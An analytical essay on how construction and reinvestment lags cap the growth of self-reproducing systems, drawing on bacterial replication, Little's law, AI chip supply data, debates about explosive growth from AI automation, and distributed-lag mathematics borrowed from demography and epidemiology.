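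Helmstetter and Stephen Cooper solved this puzzle in 1968. They briefly gave growing cells a radioactive ingredient of DNA, fixed the cells to a membrane filter and pumped medium through it. Whenever an attached cell divided, the medium could wash off one of the newborn cells. The first newborns came from cells that had been about to divide when they took up the label, and later ones came from younger cells. The radioactivity of successive newborns therefore showed how much DNA a cell makes at each age.

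Cooper and Helmstetter concluded that fast-growing cells start a new round of chromosome copying before the previous one has finished. In a strain that needs 58 minutes to copy its chromosome and divide, a cell that doubles every 20 minutes has to start each round 2.9 generations before the division that uses it. The chromosomes that a cell passes to its daughters therefore began to be copied when the cell's grandmother was about two minutes old. According to Jun and colleagues, the average number of origins (the places where copying starts) per cell is 2 to the power of the number of generations between the start of copying and division. With a lead of 2.9 generations, the average is between seven and eight.

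The ceiling still holds, because the relevant lag is shorter than an hour. A half-copied chromosome already has two origins, and the next round of copying can start at both. The lag is therefore the wait between one start and the next at the same place on the chromosome, which biologists call the eclipse. *Does the Nucleoid Determine Cell Dimensions in Escherichia coli?* explains that the copying machinery first has to move a minimum distance along the chromosome, so the eclipse lasts only a fraction of the copying time. With M = 2, the population cannot double in less than one eclipse, but it can double in much less than an hour.

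The growth equation doesn't cover this kind of overlap, because it assumes that only finished machines fund new ones. Something similar would happen if a factory's first workshop started making parts for other factories while the rest of the site was still being built. The workshop's reinvestment lag would end the day it opened, even if the whole site took another two years to finish.

Experiments support the view that copying time does not determine how fast these bacteria grow. In the 1970s, Zaritsky and Pritchard took a mutant that cannot make thymine, an ingredient of DNA, and limited its supply. Copying slowed, but the population kept doubling at the same rate. As Jun and colleagues describe, the cells ran more rounds of copying at once and grew larger, which in economic terms means they had more work in progress.

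Biologists still disagree about other parts of the theory. Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2025), in *The design of unit cells by combining the self-reproduction systems*, report that the theory has lost favour because measurements of single cells mostly support a different account of how cells control their size. Biologists also haven't agreed on which molecular mechanisms coordinate copying with growth and division. These disagreements don't affect the solution to the puzzle, which depends only on overlapping rounds of copying.

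### Ribosomes that make ribosomes

Ribosomes are more likely than DNA to limit the growth of *E. coli*. Ribosomes are the molecular machines that build proteins from amino acids, including the proteins in ribosomes themselves. *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* (Abner, Šverns and colleagues, 2023) models a series of simplified cells and calculates how fast each could double.

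| Contents of the simplified cell | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Ribosomal proteins only | 6 minutes |
| Ribosomal proteins and enzymes that make amino acids | 16 minutes |
| The same, plus RNA and the machinery for making it | 19 minutes |
| All essential parts, making its own building blocks | 41 minutes |
| All essential parts, taking building blocks from a rich medium | 16 minutes |

The figure of six minutes for the simplest cell (362 seconds) is the number of amino acids in a ribosome's proteins divided by the number a ribosome can join per second. It is the same for any number of ribosomes, as expected from the argument about production lines. Most additions to the cell slow it down because ribosomes have to build enzymes that cannot copy themselves. In the last two rows, space on the cell membrane sets the final limit.

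These limits are payback times, in contrast to the lag that limits a loop of slow construction. A ribosome has to work for six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome, and the limit would remain even if the finished proteins assembled themselves instantly. (The model counts only what the original ribosomes make during one doubling. If new ribosomes also started work at once, the simplest cell would double in 0.693 times 362 seconds, or about four minutes.)

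The lag in this loop is the time that finished proteins take to assemble into a working ribosome. Pugatch and Bar-on estimated it from measurements of *E. coli* cells that doubled every 21.5 minutes. In these cells, 28.5% of the active ribosomes were making ribosomal proteins, and one ribosome would need 6.3 minutes to make a full set. Assuming that 15% of ribosomes were idle, they calculated that assembly takes between 5.4 and 6 minutes, about three times the usual estimate. This figure is very sensitive to ribosome speed, and if ribosomes worked about 10% more slowly, the implied assembly time would be only two minutes.

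The same numbers approximately fit the fixed-lag equation. Multiplying 28.5% by 85% and dividing by 6.3 minutes gives a = 0.038 per minute, so the average ribosome makes the protein for a new one every 26 minutes. With a lag of 5.5 minutes, aτ is 0.21, far below the threshold of 1.39. Assembly lengthens the doubling time from 18 minutes to 21.5. Most of the doubling time is therefore spent making proteins, including the many that are not part of ribosomes.

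Pugatch and Bar-on also show that time spent waiting slows growth less than time spent working. They kept the total time needed to make one ribosome fixed and varied the share spent on assembly, during which existing ribosomes are free to start on the next one. When assembly took half the time, growth was about 50% faster than when protein-making took all of it. Similarly, for factories, a year spent waiting for concrete to harden and ships to cross the ocean would slow growth less than a year in which existing machines have to work on the new plant.

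### What the ceiling argument assumes

The argument that growth cannot exceed ln(M)/τ has three premises: the lag cannot fall below τ, no machine can fund more than M copies, and every essential input comes from inside the loop. The bound follows if all three are true, but each can fail.

The ceiling is inversely proportional to the lag, so if builders can halve the lag, the maximum growth rate doubles. Getting the same gain from a larger M would require going, for example, from 10 copies per machine to 100. A ceiling calculated from today's construction times therefore holds only if those times do not fall.

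The limit on M is hard to establish for machines nobody has designed yet, because better machines may fund more copies each year, last longer, or both. Without that limit, the growth rate can rise indefinitely, but only if productivity increases by very large amounts, as shown above. A rough upper limit on a can still support an argument for a practical ceiling, because the growth rate is so insensitive to a.

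Inputs from outside the loop can push growth above the ceiling for a time. In a rich medium, for example, the simplified bacteria do not have to build the machinery for making amino acids, and their shortest doubling time falls from 41 minutes to 16. A small robot industry can likewise grow faster than its own robots could expand it, as long as a much larger economy of human workers supplies it with chips and motors. That growth has to slow once the industry outgrows its suppliers, just as bacteria stop growing when they have used up the medium. But if production needs an outside input that reinvestment cannot multiply, such as land, growth may stay well below ln(M)/τ, and shortening the lag would then do little to speed it up.

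## Latency and throughput in arguments about explosive growth

People arguing about how fast an automated economy could grow often confuse latency with throughput. Latency is the time one item takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of items finished per unit of time. A satellite link, for example, can carry a lot of data per second (high throughput) even though each message takes a quarter of a second to arrive (high latency). For an industry that builds factories, latency is the time it takes to build one, and throughput is the number that open each year.

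### Little's law

A rule from operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations run, connects the two:

items in progress = throughput × latency.

John Little proved in 1961 that the average number of projects in progress equals the rate at which they finish multiplied by the average time each takes. This is known as Little's law. If 100 factories open every year and each takes two years to build, then 200 are under construction at any moment, because builders started that many in the past two years. To open 200 a year, builders need 400 sites in progress. The law concerns averages, so it still holds if some factories take one year and others three.

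Latency alone therefore does not limit throughput. A longer build time only means that builders need more sites open at once to maintain the same throughput, though shortages of cranes, cement or electricians may limit how many they can open.

The last steps in making an AI chip are an example. Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes this happens about eight weeks before the chip ships. Packaging capacity is measured in wafers, the discs that each carry many chips through production. It grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. By Little's law, at full capacity about 27,000 wafers would be between packaging and shipment at the first date and about 130,000 at the second. Throughput rose almost fivefold with no change in the assumed latency.

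### When finished factories supply the next ones

So far, somebody else has paid for the factories. Now suppose that the factories make the parts for new factories and are the only source of them. The number of finished factories then determines how many new ones can be started, so latency affects growth.

Suppose factory openings double every year, with 100 this year, 200 next year and 400 the year after. If each factory takes two years to build, the 600 due to open in the next two years are all under construction at the end of this year. With a steady 100 openings a year, only 200 would be under construction. Little's law assumes a steady flow, so in a growing economy, multiplying current openings by latency underestimates the number of factories under construction, because builders are starting more factories than they finish.

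If openings have always doubled, there are 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 working factories, so there are three unfinished factories for every working one.

This agrees with the ratio that the growth equation gave earlier for any steady growth rate without depreciation:

work in progress / working capital = e^(gτ) − 1.

When growth is slow this is close to gτ, the figure from Little's law. It rises much faster than gτ as growth speeds up.

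| Doubling time | Unfinished capital per unit of working capital, one-year build | The same, two-year build | Unfinished share of all capital, two-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.04 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 5 years | 0.15 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 2 years | 0.41 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 year | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 months | 3 | 15 | 94% |
| 3 months | 15 | 255 | 99.6% |

The first row is roughly today's world economy, where unfinished projects are a small share of capital. In the last row, the economy has 256 units of capital for each one that works, and the output of each working machine has to fund about 710 copies of it a year. Depreciation adds to the pipeline because some of the capital under construction will only replace what wears out, and this multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ/g. At δ = 3% a year, that nearly doubles the figures in the first row but adds only 4% to the figures for an economy that doubles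 every year.

The same arithmetic appears in real data on a small scale. Epoch AI had to count memory made at least eight weeks earlier to estimate the supply available for AI chips shipped in 2025. Sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind these chips use, were about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The eight-week shift reduces the 2025 figure to $31.6 billion. Growth from 18 to 35 in a year means g = 0.66, and e^(−gτ) for eight weeks is 0.90, which gives the same $31.6 billion. The eight-week lag therefore reduces the available supply by a tenth. At the same growth rate, a three-year lag would reduce it by 86%.

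### Two opposite errors

Capacity can double in one year even if each factory takes two years to build, as long as builders start enough factories in time. In the example above, 200 factories are operating at the end of this year and 400 at the end of next year, although each took two years to build. It is therefore a mistake to treat latency as a cap on throughput.

The conclusion can still be true if the factories are not productive enough. For the number of factories to keep doubling every year, each working factory in the example has to supply parts for 2.8 new ones a year.

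Over a short period, build time does cap capacity, because a plant ordered today can't open until it is built. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses this sound, short-run version of the argument. It concludes that past investment by a few cautious companies has "effectively capped" AI chip production. The largest is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though AI spending took off after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. New plants take two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so the industry was short of capacity in 2026.

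Build time limits how fast an economy can grow, even if many plants can be built at once. It matters little for a small industry inside a large economy, because outsiders supply the money and materials, and a longer build time only delays the openings once. But the economy as a whole has to supply its own materials. Building a million plants at once would take the output of a far larger economy, and longer build times slow the growth needed to reach that size.

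### Clancy and Besiroglu on waiting

In *The Great Inflection*, a written debate from June 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu come close to both errors but make neither. Besiroglu, a researcher at Epoch AI, thought explosive growth about 65% likely if AI automates most human work, while Clancy, an economist, put it at 10–20%. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, lasting a decade or more.

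Most of Clancy's argument concerns throughput. Clancy compares innovation to an assembly line whose slowest worker sets the pace. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the line moves no faster unless the displaced workers can help with the rest. But Clancy also lists time itself as a constraint, beginning with the time crops need to grow.

The growing time of crops would not by itself keep agriculture to its historical pace. If each grain of wheat yields twenty in a season, farmers who replant the whole harvest can multiply their crop twentyfold by the next one, as long as they have enough land, water and fertiliser. Land is the more serious limit, and it restricts throughput. Clancy's argument against explosive growth rests on the accumulation of "a billion little bottlenecks", of which growing time is only one.

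Clancy's other example, research, is stronger because latency does limit progress there. Scientists often need the result of one test to design the next. If five tests have to follow one another and each takes a year, the programme takes five years no matter how many laboratories join in.

Besiroglu replies that researchers could run some of the tests in parallel instead of in sequence. For example, "tens or hundreds of rockets could be launched basically simultaneously" instead of one each year, with a redesign after each explosion. Besiroglu concedes that this rules out refining each design after the last failure and might be wasteful, but expects people in a richer economy to accept the waste. If engineers learned as much from a hundred simultaneous launches as from five annual ones, the programme would finish four years sooner.

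Build time still matters under Besiroglu's proposal, because each rocket takes as long to build as before, but the proposal uses more output to reduce the number of test rounds. How far this tradeoff can go is an empirical question, and Clancy fairly calls several of these rebuttals speculative. (Phil Trammell has since analysed the tradeoff for research in general.) The reply does not apply to capital that reproduces itself, though. Researchers may learn as much from a hundred simultaneous experiments as from several rounds of testing, but building a hundred factories at once cannot replace several generations of factories, because each generation has to produce the materials for the next.

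In another remark, Besiroglu comes closer to dismissing build time, expecting that more spending on hardware would soon increase the number of AI workers, which run on chips. This is reasonable over a decade, and Besiroglu points out that the computing used to train AI systems had doubled about every six months. But extra spending may add few chips within a year or two. According to CNAS, TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity, and long-term contracts make some capacity unavailable at any price.

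At the end of the debate, Besiroglu notes that it has not covered delays in investment. He and Erdil took up that subject later in 2023, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*.

### Can a larger chip industry make up for slow plants?

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling advanced chip production every year could be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production."

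By Little's law, if chip plants take twice as long to build, the economy can keep the same number opening each year by having twice as many under construction. But the extra projects use resources that could have gone into investments that produce returns sooner.

Suppose the economy grows at 0.6 per year, close to Binder's own estimate with lags included. Resources that go into a plant with a two-year lead time could instead have multiplied by e^(0.6 × 2), or about 3.3, by the time the plant opens, so the plant effectively costs 3.3 times its price.

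The effect on growth depends on how much of the capital has the long lead. Suppose that the economy would grow at a = 0.6 if all capital started work immediately, with no depreciation, but that a share φ of the capital, measured by its price, takes two years. Production needs both kinds in fixed proportions. A unit of the mixture then effectively costs (1 − φ) + φ · e^(gτ), and the growth rate satisfies

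g · [(1 − φ) + φ · e^(gτ)] = a.

| Share of capital with a two-year lead | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Effective cost of the slow capital, as a multiple of its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0.60 | 14 months | 3.3 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 15 months | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 16 months | 2.8 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 18 months | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 22 months | 2.1 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 26 months | 1.9 |

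The last column falls because a delay forgoes less growth when the economy is growing more slowly. If chip plants are 5% of all capital, their two-year lead time adds little more than a month to the doubling time, and Binder's answer holds. If half of all capital has a two-year lead time, the economy takes eight months longer to double, and enlarging the slow sector does not remove those extra months.

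But two years may be too short for chip plants. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said they take two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. At a growth rate of 0.6, a lead of three years multiplies the effective cost by 6 and a lead of five years by 20. With a four-year lead, a 5% share of capital slows growth almost as much as a 20% share does with a two-year lead. These figures are somewhat too high for real plants, which pay for much of their equipment late in construction and sell some chips while they ramp up.

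The answer depends mostly on chips remaining a small input. Djbinder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher than assumed could be a strong drag on growth, but expects those costs to fall before long. Djbinder also says that the analysis did not look at semiconductors in detail, so a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector of the data.

The two commenters may also have had different periods in mind. Binder's post calculates how fast an economy could grow once its industries are in the right proportions for growth, when the larger chip sector already exists. An economy that automates tomorrow will start with only its existing chip plants. Expanding the sector takes at least one lead time. Until then, a chip shortage can limit growth even if chips are a tiny share of capital, unless producers can manage with fewer.

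### How AI chip supply outpaces the building of plants

In Epoch AI's collection *AI chips*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Building a chip plant takes much longer than that, so AI chips might seem to show that lags do not matter.

Part of the explanation is that chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), performance per chip has grown roughly 1.6 times a year since 2015. Total computing power sold has grown about 2.5 times a year. If performance kept to its usual pace, the number of chips also grew about 1.6 times a year, doubling every 19 months. In that case, better designs and larger numbers of chips contributed about equally. Existing plants can often produce new designs, so the half of the growth that comes from better designs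 does not have to wait for new buildings.

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, because the newer chips were also more powerful. Nobody can build a chip plant in three months, so the additional chips had to come from plants that already existed or were about to open.

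AI companies also took capacity from other buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2024 and 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, which carry processors rather than memory. The rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. The designers could get more wafers by outbidding those industries, without waiting for a new plant.

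TSMC has also increased output from its existing plants. According to CNAS, TSMC's lines for 3-nanometre chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above 100% from late 2025, partly because the company delayed maintenance. Going from 70% to 100% yields 43% more wafers from the same buildings. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* adds that the company is converting equipment for the older 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips.

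None of this contradicts the growth equation, which describes a closed loop with constant technology. Better designs raise output per unit of capital, which the equation holds fixed. The AI industry also takes in wafers from outside that would have gone into phones, much as bacteria in a rich medium take in amino acids they would otherwise have to make. Most of the money comes from outside too. According to CNAS, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure. AI chips do not yet build chip plants, so we cannot infer from their sales how fast an economy that reproduces all its own capital would grow.

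Growth through reallocation also ends once an industry uses the whole supply. An industry that uses 11% of a supply can expand ninefold, or a little over three doublings, by taking the rest. AI already accounts for more than half of the demand for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, which leaves less than one doubling. The shift has raised prices for other users, and CNAS reports that some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Once there is no more supply to reallocate, growth in the AI industry's chip numbers will depend on new plants.

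*AI칩 수요폭발 이정도였나* (도, 2026), a Korean news report from September, describes TSMC as building 20 plants and still falling far short of demand. Each plant takes two to three years to build, so by Little's law seven to ten open each year. TSMC can raise that number by starting more plants, but it has to guess demand years ahead. If the number of AI chips keeps growing 1.6 times a year, a plant that opens in three years will enter a market about four times the size of today's.

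Latency also lowers throughput, because a wrong guess about future demand is expensive and companies therefore start fewer plants than they could. CNAS describes how high prices in the memory industry encourage companies to build, and by the time the plants open there are often too many of them. Kalecki's business cycle works the same way. This pattern has helped to reduce the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI is real.

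The supply of skilled workers also limits throughput. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of these workers will constrain the growth of chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they still consider a large expansion plausible. Full automation would remove this constraint, but the plants would still take time to build.

Sales figures do not yet show whether slow construction is holding back the growth of computing power. Computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but 2023 was exceptional because of the surge after ChatGPT and the arrival of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

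## Lags that are spread out over time

So far every project has had the same lag, but real lags vary. A machine tool may be in use a few weeks after its owner pays for it, while a chip plant takes years, and even two plants of the same design rarely take equally long. This range of durations is called a distributed lag. Two economies with the same average lag can grow at very different rates because growth also depends on the spread around the average. The spread speeds growth if the capital that arrives early can be used on its own, and slows growth if early purchases can't be used until later ones arrive.

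### Erdil and Besiroglu's delay model

In the last appendix of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu test whether investment delays undermine their case for explosive growth. In their model, owners set aside aK per year for new capital, but the flow of capital into service, I, catches up with this amount only gradually:

dK/dt = I,

dI/dt = η(aK − I).

The constant η sets how quickly I adjusts to saving. If saving jumps to a new level, I closes half the gap in 0.693/η years. I is an exponential moving average of past saving, in which money saved u years ago has a weight proportional to e^(−ηu). Equivalently, every unit of capital on order has the same chance of entering use on any given day, however long it has been on order. The average wait is 1/η years.

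In steady growth I equals gK, and dI/dt equals g²K. The second equation then becomes g² = η(a − g), which has the positive solution

g = η(−1 + √(1 + 4a/η))/2.

If adjustment is instant, the growth rate g equals a, the rate without a lag. If the adjustment rate η equals a, growth is 61.8% of the no-lag rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think the average delay is probably a few years and expect it to lower growth by roughly this kind of constant factor. They conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored" because the output of capital and the saving share are much more uncertain. They do suggest choosing slightly more cautious values for both.

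Their own central numbers broadly support this. They estimate that the hardware for one AI worker costs about $15,000. With a saving share of 20% and no lag, the economy grows at 0.3 per year, their threshold for explosive growth. An average lag of three years lowers this to 0.19. To get back to 0.3, people would have to save 38%, or the cost of an AI worker would have to fall to about $6,000. That fall is modest given how rough the cost estimate is. The estimate depends on how much computation matches a human brain, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a plausible range for that spanning four orders of magnitude.

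(The appendix also seems to contain a slip. It puts A, the output per unit of capital, at 2/3 per year and infers that delays matter only if they are much longer than 18 months. At $15,000 per worker, the formula in the preceding appendix gives 1.5 per year, the reciprocal of 2/3, so the 18 months should be eight.)

### Comparison with a fixed lag

With an average lag of one year, the moving-average model and the fixed-lag equation give these results:

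| Reinvestment rate a (per year) | Growth rate, moving average | Growth rate, fixed lag | Doubling time, moving average | Doubling time, fixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 23 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 13 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.75 | 94 days | 145 days |
| 100 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 27 days | 75 days |
| 1,000 | 31 | 5.2 | 8 days | 48 days |

The choice of model hardly matters in the first two rows, so Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion holds for moderate growth. In the last row, the economy doubles six times as fast in their model as it does with a fixed lag. At high productivity, the growth rate in their model rises with the square root of a, so a hundredfold increase in a raises it about tenfold, whereas with a fixed lag it rises only with the logarithm of a. For the economy to double every week, each machine would have to fund about 1,300 copies a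 year in their model, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁷ if every project took exactly a year.

Their model has no practical ceiling on growth because some investment becomes productive almost at once. With an average lag of a year, 2% of the capital ordered today is in use within a week. A very productive economy can grow mainly from these early arrivals. At a = 100, the average unit entering service was ordered only five weeks earlier, although the average order takes a year. Slower orders add little when they arrive because they were placed when the economy was much smaller.

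Factories do not arrive like this, and even a short minimum wait brings back the practical ceiling on growth. Suppose nothing can start work in less than a month, and the remaining eleven months of the average lag follow the moving-average pattern. At a = 1,000, growth is then 16 per year instead of 31. At a = 1,000,000, it is 66 instead of 1,000. For extreme growth, the shortest possible lag therefore matters more than the average lag.

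### Lags made of several stages

A project usually goes through several stages, such as design, groundwork, construction and testing. Suppose that there are n stages, that each takes τ/n years on average, and that a project has a constant chance of finishing its current stage at any moment. Each stage is then a small version of Erdil and Besiroglu's delay. If x is the amount of capital in a stage, it changes at the rate

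dx/dt = inflow − (n/τ) · x.

In steady growth dx/dt equals gx, so the outflow, (n/τ) · x, is the inflow divided by 1 + gτ/n. After n stages the inflow has gone through n such divisions, and the growth rate satisfies

g · (1 + gτ/n)^n = a.

With one stage, this is Erdil and Besiroglu's model. As n increases, the bracketed term raised to the power n approaches e^(gτ), which gives the fixed-lag equation. Projects' total lags also become more alike, because a project that is slow in one stage is often quick in another. *Time Is Of The Essence* (2020), a mathematical paper on such chains, gives the standard deviation of the total lag as the mean divided by √n.

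| Number of stages | Standard deviation, as a share of the average lag | Share at work within a tenth of the average lag | Growth rate at a = 1 | Growth rate at a = 10 | Growth rate at a = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 0.62 | 2.70 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 71% | 1.8% | 0.59 | 2.23 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.08% | 0.58 | 1.99 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.00001% | 0.57 | 1.84 | 3.9 |
| Fixed lag | 0% | 0% | 0.57 | 1.75 | 3.4 |

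The average lag is one year in every row. Splitting the lag into just four stages removes most of the difference at a = 100, because a project finishes very early only if all four stages are short.

Mathematicians call this method the linear chain trick. *Generalizations of the 'Linear Chain Trick'* (2018) explains that it splits a state with a complicated waiting time into a series of stages with simple ones. A computer can then solve the model using ordinary differential equations, which need only the current amount in each stage, not the whole history of investment. Guerrini, Krawiec and Szydłowski (2020), in *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE*, used chains of one and two stages in a growth model with Kalecki's investment delay. They consider distributed lags more realistic than fixed ones. With an investment function estimated for France,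 the model produced lasting cycles only for a middle range of growth rates.

### The Euler–Lotka equation

Demographers have an equation that covers every possible spread. Leonhard Euler derived a special case in 1760, and Alfred Lotka found the continuous version in the early twentieth century. Consider a population that grows steadily at the rate g, and let n(u) be the number of daughters that a woman of age u has per year, on average, counting women who died before that age as having none. The mothers of age u were born u years ago, when there were e^(−gu) times as many births as now. Adding up their daughters over all ages must give today's births, so

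1 = ∫ e^(−gu) · n(u) du.

For machines, "birth" can be the moment when an owner pays. If a machine starts work after exactly τ years and funds a copies a year for L years, then n(u) equals a between the ages τ and τ + L and zero otherwise. The integral then gives the same equation as the earlier model of machines with a fixed working life. If machines last forever and their lags have the distribution f(u), the corresponding growth equation is

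g = a · ∫ e^(−gu) · f(u) du.

Epidemiologists use the same mathematics to work out how contagious a disease is. They observe an epidemic's growth rate r and its generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. From these they infer the reproductive number R, the number of people each case infects, which corresponds to a machine's lifetime multiplication M. For a long time they had two formulas to choose from, R = 1 + rT and R = e^(rT), where T is the average generation interval. For hepatitis C, with growth of 9.6% a year and an interval of about 20 years, the first gives 2.9 and the second 6.8.

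Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that the two formulas differ only in the spread they assume. The first is correct if the intervals have the exponential distribution of Erdil and Besiroglu's lags, the second if all intervals are equal. They put any other distribution w(u) into the Euler–Lotka equation:

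1/R = ∫ e^(−ru) · w(u) du.

They also proved that, for a given growth rate and average interval, R is largest when all intervals are equal, so for a given R and average interval, an epidemic grows most slowly when all intervals are equal. Their example was the 1918 influenza, which grew at 0.20 per day in the median American city. A Japanese study of households had found an average interval of 2.85 days, with a standard deviation of 0.93 days. R would be 1.77 if the intervals were equal, 1.57 if they were exponentially distributed, and 1.73 if they were distributed as observed. The equation is still standard, and *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* calls it the Wallinga-Lipsitch equation.

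The result affects the ceiling of ln(M)/τ on the growth of machines that wear out. With M = 10 and a fixed lag of one year, the ceiling was 2.3 per year. If the intervals between generations only average one year and have an exponential distribution, the first formula gives M − 1, or 9 per year. For the staged case, *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a formula that becomes

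g = n · (M^(1/n) − 1)/τ

in the notation used here, and four stages give 3.1 per year. The ceiling is therefore safe only if τ is the shortest possible lag. A ceiling calculated from an average construction time can be too low.

Bacteria are the case M = 2. If every cell divides after exactly τ minutes, the population grows at 0.693/τ. *Non-genetic variability* (2020), a review of differences between genetically identical cells, points out that the population grows at 1/τ if division times have an exponential distribution with the same average. This is 44% faster, so cells with an average division time of 20 minutes would double in number every 14 minutes.

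### When spread speeds growth and when it slows it

Spreading out the lags shortens the doubling time if the average lag stays the same. If each machine funds 1.39 copies a year and every copy takes one year to start work, the economy doubles every year, as the earlier threshold for doubling within one lag implies. Suppose instead that half the copies take six months and half take eighteen. In an economy that doubles every year, the stock was 71% of today's size six months ago and 35% eighteen months ago. These average 53%, compared with 50% a year ago, so more capital arrives and the doubling time falls to 11.6 months. This happens because the early machines fund copies of their own while the late ones are still on order, and this gain exceeds the loss from the late ones. The curve e^(−gu) is convex, so its average over a range of lags is higher than its value at the average lag (Jensen's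 inequality).

Suppose instead that all machines are alike, but each needs two inputs of equal price. Owners must buy one input six months before the machine starts and the other eighteen months before. The average lead time is again one year, but the early purchase now slows growth. In an economy that doubles every year, the effective cost of an input is 1.41 times its price with a six-month lead and 2.83 times with an eighteen-month lead. The effective cost of a machine is therefore 2.12 times its price, compared with 2 times if owners bought both inputs a year ahead. Because of this higher cost, the economy takes 12.4 months to double.

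The difference between the two cases grows with productivity:

| Timing, with an average of one year | Doubling time at a = 1.39 | Doubling time at a = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the machines start after 6 months, half after 18 | 11.6 months | 54 days |
| All machines start after one year | 12 months | 75 days |
| Every machine needs half its inputs 6 months ahead, half 18 months ahead | 12.4 months | 90 days |

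In general, if w(v) is the share of a machine's price that owners must commit v years before it starts work, the growth rate satisfies

g · ∫ e^(gv) · w(v) dv = a.

If these lead times follow Erdil and Besiroglu's exponential distribution, g = a/(1 + aτ), where τ is the average lead time. With τ = 1, growth is 0.5 per year at a = 1 and 0.99 at a = 100, and it stays below 1 per year at any productivity. The exponential distribution therefore imposes a strict ceiling on growth when every machine needs all its inputs, even though it removes the practical ceiling when machines arrive independently. The strict ceiling depends on a few inputs with extremely long lead times. If no input has a lead time of more than a few years, growth has no strict maximum and again rises roughly with the logarithm of a.

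Which case applies depends on why the lags differ. If some machines were known to arrive sooner than equally good ones at the same price, owners would order only the quick ones. The faster growth in the first row of the table therefore requires the differences to be unpredictable, as when bad weather delays one site but not another. Predictable differences mostly arise because an economy needs different kinds of capital together. A chip plant is useless without power lines, and finishing the power lines first does not make the plant open sooner. The slow chip plants in the earlier calculation lowered growth because the economy needed them in a fixed proportion to other capital.

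### Spending evenly during construction

A builder seldom pays for a whole factory on the first day. Suppose that construction takes T years and that owners spend the same amount every year until the factory opens. As before, work in progress is K(t + T) − K(t), and each unit of it absorbs 1/T of its price per year. If owners spend everything they have set aside, then

a · K(t) = [K(t + T) − K(t)]/T,

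which rearranges to K(t + T) = (1 + aT) · K(t). The stock therefore multiplies by 1 + aT in each build time, and the growth rate is

g = ln(1 + aT)/T.

With a = 1 and T = 1, the stock doubles in exactly one year. It would take 15 months if owners had to pay the full price at the start. Spreading the payments helps because most of the money is tied up for less than a year. Growth still rises only with the logarithm of a, because some of the spending on every factory comes a full build time before it opens.

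A common rule of thumb, which Binder also uses, is that the effective lag is half the construction time. The average unit of spending does wait for T/2 years. But the earliest spending costs more than its share, for the same reason as the input that owners had to buy eighteen months ahead, so the true effective lag is always somewhat longer. For a one-year build, the rule performs as follows:

| Reinvestment rate a (per year) | Doubling time with even spending | Doubling time according to the rule | Fixed lag that gives the correct answer |
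|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.5 months | 20.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 1 | 12.0 months | 11.8 months | 6.3 months |
| 10 | 106 days | 95 days | 7.1 months |
| 100 | 55 days | 44 days | 8.0 months |
| 1,000 | 37 days | 27 days | 8.6 months |

The rule is very accurate for slow and moderate growth. The correct lag is approximately T/2 + gT²/24, so in an economy that grows at 0.6 per year, a two-year build has an effective lag of 1.1 years rather than the 1 year the rule gives. But at a = 1,000, the rule gives a doubling time about a quarter too short.

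If spending is perfectly even over the build time, the equation K(t + T) = (1 + aT) · K(t) holds at every moment, not only in steady growth. Any bump in the stock therefore returns one build time later, larger by the same factor as the economy. The effects of the starting conditions never fade, whereas they do when owners pay at the start. In practice, differences in build time between projects would blur these effects.

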